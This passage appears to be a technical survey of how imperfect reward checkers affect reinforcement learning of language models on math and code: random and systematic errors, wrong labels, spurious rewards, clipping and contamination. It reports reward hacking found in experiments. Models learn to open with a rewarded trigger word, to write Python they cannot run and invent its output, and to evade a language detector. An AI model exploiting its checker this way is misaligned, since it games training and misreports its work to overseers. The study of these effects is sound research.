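As with sound and unsound reasoning, the sign of $J$ determines whether training improves or worsens the model. Reversing half of all verdicts at random gives $J = 0$, and the model only drifts. With a false positive rate of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 70 percent, wrong answers earn 0.6 on average and right ones 0.3, so $J$ is −0.3 and the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with corrupted test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

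False positives lowered scores more than false negatives at the same $J$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists scores from that experiment. At $J = 0.3$, the model scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. The standard deviation of the rewards may explain the difference. If a model solves 20 percent of its problems, 10 percent false positives and 60 percent false negatives give a standard deviation of 0.37. Swapping the two rates raises it to 0.47, which weakens the training signal.

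### How long the delay lasts

In Rad and colleagues' equation, a positive $J$ affects only the speed of learning. They estimate that a checker with a $J$ of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps as a clean checker, but the equation implies a longer delay toward the end. In the example with 20 and 30 percent errors, assuming one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, a model that starts out wrong half of the time needs 2.4 times as many steps to get down to 10 percent wrong answers and about five times as many to get down to 1 percent. With a clean checker, the rewards vary less as the model improves, so dividing by their standard deviation keeps the updates large. Random rejections of right answers keep the standard deviation high, so the division enlarges the updates less.

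A delay lowers the final success rate when training stops after a fixed number of steps. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that, with a KL penalty, random errors lower the final success rate no matter how long training lasts. This effect is negligible at the penalty strength used in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.04. For the example checker and a model that initially solves the problem half of the time, their formula gives a drop in success rate of less than one in a billion.

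They measured much larger losses, from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points depending on the model and the error rates. With 20 percent false positives and 30 percent false negatives, Qwen3-0.6B reached 65.9 percent on GSM8K, compared with 74.3 percent without errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length and no clipping, and that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

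### Reversing the rewards of whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the reward of every rollout for a random share of the questions, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40 percent of questions reversed, where $J$ is only 0.2, the model's MATH-500 score still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent for clean rewards. Training failed at 50 percent, where $J$ is zero.

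Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30 percent of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. They attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability. PPO's baseline may also have contributed. When every rollout for a question is wrong, reversing the rewards gives each one a 1. GRPO would then calculate advantages of zero, but PPO compares the rewards with a learned estimate and reinforces all the wrong answers. These errors cancel on average, but a weak model produces many such groups, which add much more noise.

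Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined how the errors are distributed within a group. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems and scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed. Reversing the results of a whole group turns its advantages $A$ into exactly $-A$. If this happens with probability $q$, the average is

$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A$$

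The model's best validation score was 0.900 with clean rewards and 0.891 with 10 percent of groups reversed. Reversing 10 percent of individual rollouts lowered it to 0.864, and reversing 10 percent of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. The last two scores come from only two runs each.

This difference is expected when every program in a group is correct. Reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from it. Reversing each reward independently with a 10 percent probability changes at least one of the eight 57 percent of the time. If exactly one changes, GRPO gives that correct program an advantage of −2.65. Lv and colleagues had instead assumed that reversing individual rollouts would hardly matter.

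When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for up to 20 percent of groups, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean runs. At 30 percent, it was 2 points lower than in the clean runs. Larger drops remain possible because the study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

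### Rewarding phrases instead of answers

Lv and colleagues suspected that solutions with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, which would explain why rewarding them did little harm. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded 40 phrases that were common in a successfully trained model's solutions, such as "we know that", "let me check" and "therefore". Each phrase in a response added 0.025 to the reward, and a penalty discouraged repetition.

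Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.21 percent on MATH-500 with this reward. Accuracy later declined because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space, in one example after it had found the right answer.

If a model can get from 5 to 70 percent without any information about correctness, only about 5.6 points of the clean run's peak in the reversed-rewards experiment depend on checking answers. The run with rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions kept about a third of those points. Most of the apparent robustness to reversed rewards therefore comes from gains that hardly depend on the checker. The gains that some models make from purely random rewards also hardly depend on it.

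The results from training with the phrase reward don't show that the reasoning became sound either. "Therefore" earns the same reward whether or not the conclusion after it is valid, and Lv and colleagues measured only final answers.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Random errors are independent of what the model writes, so the model can't learn to cause or avoid them. Systematic errors depend on properties of the question or the response. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO and added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker:

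| Error in the checker | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
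| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. The models still learned when the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector.

Systematic false positives were much more harmful. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every response earned the full reward, the advantages disappeared and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the models learned to write code they could not run and then make up a result. Training reinforced this in place of working arithmetic because it also earned the full reward.

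Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes by two properties of the trigger: how often it appears before training and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of response $y$ under the perfect checker. A positive value means that these responses are right more often than average. The researchers then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

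| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct solutions and led to a plateau. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but did little harm if they were rare. A response with "let me verify" always earned the full reward, so the corrupted checker never penalized the phrase. Its disappearance is consistent with common rewarded strategies displacing rare ones.

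The effect also depended on how often the checker accepted "python" responses. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the error, because such responses earn about 0.5 on average, which is below the group's mean once the model answers more than half of the problems correctly. At 80 percent, ordinary solutions must become much more accurate before they earn more than "python" responses, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

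Error rates measured before training did not predict these results. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, while another accepted errors in only one direction. The second made fewer mistakes, but models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used a language model as the checker. Both judges they tried accepted more than 90 percent of correct programs, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Training with the larger judge reached a score of 0.871. With the smaller one, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising.

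When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker every tenth step, runs that had stalled mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse with "python" required using one every second step.

### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

An incorrect reference answer is another kind of systematic error. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from an existing dataset whose labels were supposedly all wrong, because they came from incorrect answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using GPT-5 Pro, equivalence checks and manual review, they excluded 16.4 percent of the data, mostly because the labels were correct. They trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

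Training on wrong labels instead of clean ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME and 8.5 on the AMC, another American competition. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 percent of labels wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. The model trained only on wrong labels did slightly better than its base model with one attempt but worse with several.

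Such labels are worse than random errors, as the index $J$ shows. On a mislabeled question, the checker rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 1 and $J$ equals minus the false-positive rate. If 30 percent of the model's wrong responses match the label, $J$ is −0.3 on that question, and training pushes the model toward its own mistake. With 10 percent of questions mislabeled this way, the average $J$ is still 0.87, which hides the problem. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model earned 149 percent more reward on the wrong labels than on the right ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give.

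Using random integers as labels did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. The index $J$ doesn't explain this drop, because responses almost never match a random integer and $J$ is therefore close to zero.

The effect also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced labels with the most common wrong answer among 96 responses to each question. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

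Zhu and Kang found similar losses from human errors in training data. They checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the corrected tasks instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, developers can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

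$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_+}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

With a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. Right answers then average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. Standard GRPO would cancel this adjustment, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The team therefore also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the corruption, or uses Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by it.

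For Qwen3-0.6B, the correction raised accuracy under these error rates from 65.9 to 70.6 percent, recovering about half the loss. It also helped with learned reward models whose error rates the team estimated from labeled examples. In the best case, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.5 to 59.2 percent.

The correction doesn't identify which rewards are wrong. If the same error rates apply to every question, it multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by $1/J$, which is 2 in this example. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe another team's correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Changing the learning rate can compensate for a weak signal but not for one that points the wrong way. When Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on data with 50 percent wrong labels, it did not consistently beat plain GRPO, even though they supplied the true error rates.

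### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Gupta and Joshi point out that the papers by Plesner and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang study different kinds of errors, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards in one pass through the data usually had correct ones in the next. Zhu and Kang studied wrong labels, which stay the same in every pass and keep reinforcing the same wrong answer.

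The measured losses are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 1.4 points with 25 percent of groups reversed, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10 percent of labels wrong. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but both are small losses at moderate error rates. The two results disagree more with the experiments on trigger words, where an error that is rare at first can become dominant during training.

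### What this means for flawed positives

Gupta and Joshi note that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, accepting a right answer with flawed steps is a checker error. This error is systematic. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, so it earns the reward every time the problem comes up, and the model can learn to do it more often.

Two checkers with the same initial $J$ can therefore have different effects. Suppose 40 percent of rollouts are sound and always earn the reward, and 30 percent of the unsound ones also earn it. $J$ is then 0.7 and the mean reward is 0.58. If the checker rewards unsound rollouts at random, each kind of unsound reasoning earns 0.3 on average, which is below the mean, so it becomes rarer. But if the rewarded unsound rollouts all use one shortcut that always works, the shortcut earns 1, as much as sound reasoning, and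 training reinforces both. $J$ then falls toward zero as the other unsound rollouts disappear.

Most shortcuts work only some of the time, like the trigger that the checker accepted in 50 or 80 percent of cases. Experiments with random errors can't show which shortcuts persist, because the errors don't consistently favor any strategy.

Trigger words are an imperfect comparison for shortcuts that reach the right answer, because responses with "python" had wrong answers and the damage showed up as lower accuracy. Such shortcuts can spread while accuracy rises, and all of these experiments measured accuracy rather than the validity of the reasoning.

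## Why random and wrong rewards can raise scores

If a coin flip decides every reward, Youden's index is zero and training should only make the model drift. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4 to about 71 percent. Rewards for correct answers raised it to about 78 percent. A higher score after training on outcome rewards is therefore weak evidence that the rewards taught the model to reason.

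### Six rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of competition problems, with 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. They compared these rewards:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
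| One example | The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The probability of a random reward hardly affected the final score, as long as it was above zero. Training worked with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, although at 0.001 only about one of the 64 groups in each batch contained a rewarded rollout. With a probability of zero, the model did not change because all advantages were zero.

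Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the incorrect labels are close to the right answer, so the solutions that match them are largely correct. A rollout also has to state a readable answer to match any label. Zhu and Kang removed the correct labels from a dataset of this kind and found that training the same model on the remaining wrong ones improved it only slightly.

The results did not carry over to other model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and incorrect rewards.

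The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Why a coin flip should teach nothing

The policy gradient multiplies each rollout's advantage by the direction that makes the rollout more likely. A random reward is independent of what the model wrote, so the average of this product is the product of the averages:

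$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_i\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = 0$$

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and random rewards give every rollout the same chance of each value, so each rollout's advantage is zero on average.

When a fairly accurate model is rewarded at random, most of the rewarded rollouts are correct, but so are most of the penalized ones. These effects cancel, so the model's accuracy doesn't explain why random rewards can raise scores.

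Updates from random rewards cancel only on average. Each update still moves the model in a random direction, and a single run can end far from where it started. Explaining the gains therefore requires either a systematic push that the calculation leaves out or a reason why random movement tends to help.

### Writing code without running it

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the program's output as 10.816653826391969, and answered $3\sqrt{13}$. The model made up that output, but the number is correct to the last digit.

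Shao and colleagues call this habit code reasoning. Solutions with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for solutions without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6 percent. On average across the different rewards, 58 percent of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from words to code. With correct rewards, the share of code first rose and then fell as the model's solutions in words became more accurate.

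To test whether code caused the improvement, the team made the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score to 64.4 percent without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Rewarding any response that contained "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others.

Code can't account for the whole gain. If the model had used code on every problem and kept its 60.9 percent accuracy with code, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. When the team withheld rewards from responses containing "python", the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect labels raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the model, so code is probably one of several useful habits that training can strengthen.

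Such a habit could spread by chance. In the simplest model of random drift, a habit that starts at 65 percent eventually takes over in 65 percent of runs and disappears in the rest. Accuracy would end at 60.9 percent where the habit takes over and 28.0 percent where it disappears, which averages to the original 49.4 percent across all runs. About two runs in three would improve even though random rewards had no effect on average, so it is important to know how many runs a result comes from.

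### How clipping could favor existing habits

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping provides a systematic push. Their software made eight updates on each batch of rollouts. At the first update, the probability ratio $\rho$ of every token is 1, so clipping has no effect. Later, some ratios leave the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Averaged over the coin flips, the gradient for a token is then

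$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive constant. Inside the range, positive and negative advantages cancel. Above it, clipping removes the gradient from positive advantages but keeps that from negative ones, so the token's probability falls back. Below the range, only positive advantages count, and the probability rises.

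As with correct rewards, clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can push its probability up but never down. Clipping pushes down a token that starts at 0.02 as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write. This helps Qwen2.5-Math, whose usual methods work well, but not a model that favors a poor method. One OLMo model wrote code 98 percent of the time but was right only 21 percent of the time when it did, compared with 40 percent when it didn't.

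But common tokens should rarely get this upward push. The token at 0.85 gets it only after falling below 0.68, which takes a logit change about five times as large as the one that lifts the rare token above its limit.

The team tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways: deleting it from the code, enlarging the batch for each update, and generating fewer rollouts at a time. The last two leave only one update per batch, so the ratios stay at 1 and there is nothing to clip. With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy consistently across seeds. Without it, accuracy did not improve on average. But some runs with clipping deleted from the code still reached high scores, and the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates. The comparison therefore shows that clipping made the gains more reliable in this setup, but it does not show that the gains require clipping.

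The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's departures from the plain policy gradient, which include normalization as well as clipping. When they trained the same Qwen model on random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, two methods without these changes, its accuracy stayed the same. But their learning rate was a fifth of the one Shao and colleagues used, so the model also had less opportunity to drift.

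### A low starting score

Part of the gain reflects how poorly the model did before training. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with several prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score before training |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% |
| Prompt from an evaluation study | 61.6% |
| Prompt from another training project | 63.2% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% |

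Placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points to 68.8 percent, almost as large a gain as training with random rewards produced. Not every meaningless prompt helped, so this result is partly due to a lucky choice of prompt, but the three ordinary mathematics prompts also raised the score, by 6 to 14 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* first among papers whose reported gains they attribute to understated starting scores.

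Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the score gains that Qwen2.5-Math-7B makes when trained with random rewards. They found that the base model scored much lower when they wrapped each question in Qwen's official chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. Training with random rewards mainly brought the model back to the level it had reached without the template. This explains much of the gain, but not why the model adapts to the template when the rewards contain no information.

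### Test problems in the training data

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and checked whether the model could write the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
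| 2024 AIME | 20.0% | 0% |
| 2025 AIME | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, a newer test | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. Incomplete problems usually don't contain enough information to work out the answer, so this is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized many of them.

To see whether random rewards work without contamination, the team generated calculations with up to 20 steps from random numbers and operations. They trained the model on 700 problems with either five or ten steps and held back 300 for validation. The exact answers often have many decimals, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never be 1. They therefore rewarded an answer $a$ by its distance from the correct value $b$:

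$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, and the model eventually did better on average than the best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that mostly vanished on ten-step ones. Reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

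The experiment shows that random rewards don't produce large gains on every task, even for Qwen. It doesn't isolate contamination as the cause, because the generated calculations differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They require long, exact arithmetic, and the model may have no method it already knows but rarely uses that would help with it.

Wu and colleagues combine the contamination and clipping explanations. They argue that clipping favors memorized answers because their tokens have high probabilities, while tokens in ten-step calculations typically have probabilities around 0.5, which clipping pushes in both directions. Their account also depends on clipping having a noticeable effect.

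### A circuit for memorized answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the memorized answers inside the model. It first measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. As a Qwen model trained for 150 steps with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problem, rose. The model was thus assigning more probability to the answers while getting worse at predicting the text that led to them. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

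The team then copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the base model gave the right answer. Copying the output of the MLPs, the parts of each layer thought to store facts, restored more correct answers than copying the output of the attention heads. The effect stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening selected neurons in these layers, and they report that this left general reasoning intact.

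The neuron experiment is good evidence that these layers contribute to the gains. The evidence that they retrieve memorized answers is weaker, because the team counted a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model newly solved by writing code would also count.

This account doesn't easily explain the Minerva results either. Yan and colleagues chose Minerva as one of two contaminated tests because its scores changed so much after training, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete the wording of almost none of its problems. Qwen may have memorized solutions without the problems' exact wording, or the gains may have another cause. On LiveMathBench, random, incorrect and correct rewards all slightly improved results on the same questions, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and abilities the model already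 had.

### Is clipping too rare to matter?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with the same model, training data, learning rate and clipping range, but a different prompt. Clipping affected only about 0.1 percent of tokens and never more than 0.2 percent. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had found.

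They also prove that, in these settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio can overstate the difference over many updates, because the unclipped part points in random directions and cancels over time. If the correction always pointed the same way, it would add up to the same size after about $17^2$, or 290, independent updates. The successful runs without clipping are stronger evidence, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for gains.

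Chen and colleagues find that clipping mainly affects policy entropy. With random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains. On harder training problems, the model could become more certain without becoming more accurate.

Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. Before division by the standard deviation, an accurate checker would give the correct ones a total advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Chen and colleagues call the part of this total that random rewards fail to deliver the damage, and they show that its average is

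$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

For a group of 16 rollouts, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance is a quarter of this value, which fits their observation that more accurate models train more smoothly.

The formula doesn't explain why accuracy rises. The average damage equals the advantage that an accurate checker would give, so correct rollouts get no advantage on average, whatever the model's strength. The formula is also symmetric in correct and incorrect rollouts, so the damage is the same for a weak model with 2 correct rollouts out of 16 as for a strong one with 14.

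The experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, although it may be contaminated as well, so contamination doesn't guarantee a gain. But Chen and colleagues note that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement can't rule out memorization.

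### The same coin flips for two models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested directly whether the quality of the rollouts explains the gains. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. Each version generated a set of rollouts, and both versions then trained on each set with identical random rewards. The test consisted of newly generated arithmetic word problems:

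| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same text and the same coin flips, so the rollouts can't be the only factor. But gains varied widely between runs. The run that reached 80.0 percent accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain in its row, and the other 15 runs gained 0.4 points on average. A model that starts at 13.5 percent also has far more room to rise than to fall, so large random changes can raise the average without favoring correct answers.

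A second experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The model had no problems to solve during training, so the gain must come from a general way of responding to such instructions. The test problems were new, so memorized answers can't explain the gain, but mid-training may have included problems of the same type.

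Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model could learn to do without being told which answers are correct. They define a model's reachability as the highest expected score that any allowed training method can achieve within a fixed budget $B$:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

If the allowed training methods never use information about correctness, the average task score after random-reward training is a lower limit on the score those methods can reach from the starting model. Random rewards provably contain no such information, because replacing the answer key would leave every training run unchanged. But choosing the best of several runs by test score does use the answer key, so only the averages are valid estimates.

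Mao and colleagues applied this probe to versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training. An early version gained less than 1 point from either correct or random rewards. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points, and four of eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. They call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

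The last stage was unstable. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points in only three of them. This variation may also explain why Shao and colleagues found no gain from random rewards in OLMo-2, though they used a different test.

### Controls for studies of reasoning rewards

It remains disputed whether clipping contributes a useful push, how much of Qwen's gain comes from memorized answers, and whether random rewards help on average or only in lucky runs. A study can still test whether its own reward taught the model something, provided it includes the right comparisons:

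| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train the same model with random and format-only rewards | The gain needs no information about correctness |
| Try several prompts on the untrained model | The starting score was too low |
| Use models from several families | The gain depends on one family's habits |
| Test on problems newer than the model, or newly generated ones | The model had memorized the test |
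| Average over many runs without selecting the best | The model drifted in a lucky direction |
| Keep the number of updates equal when changing the algorithm | The runs differ in how much they trained |

The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends comparing results against a random-reward baseline and testing a wider range of models. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. These scores measure only final answers, so someone still has to read the solutions to find out whether the model derived its results or made up the output of a program.

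## Mistakes of automatic answer checkers

The checkers developers use make errors even when nobody adds them on purpose. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while unit tests and language model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers ruined some training runs but did little measurable harm in others.

### Extracting, normalizing and comparing

A rule-based checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it and the reference answer to a common form, and compares the two. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a response ends with "The answer is 0.5." A checker that extracts only boxed answers finds nothing. If the checker does find the answer, normalization may fail to remove the period. Even with the period removed, a checker that compares "0.5" with "1/2" as text rejects the answer, while one that converts both to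 numbers accepts it.

Numerical comparison can also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examined four checker configurations, one of which accepts any number within 0.01 percent of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. This checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and no such answers when the reference was smaller.

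To measure how often checkers reject correct answers, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period or a line break. The four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers. The popular library Math-Verify accepted 79.9 percent in its default configuration, and whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of its failures. A simple text normalizer scored highest, partly because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answers it is meant to handle. The normalizer rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, and counting these rejections would lower its score to about 87 percent.

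Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also use an unreduced fraction as their example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, where a checker rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that errors can also arise when parsing a reference answer changes the mathematical expression.

### How often rules reject right answers

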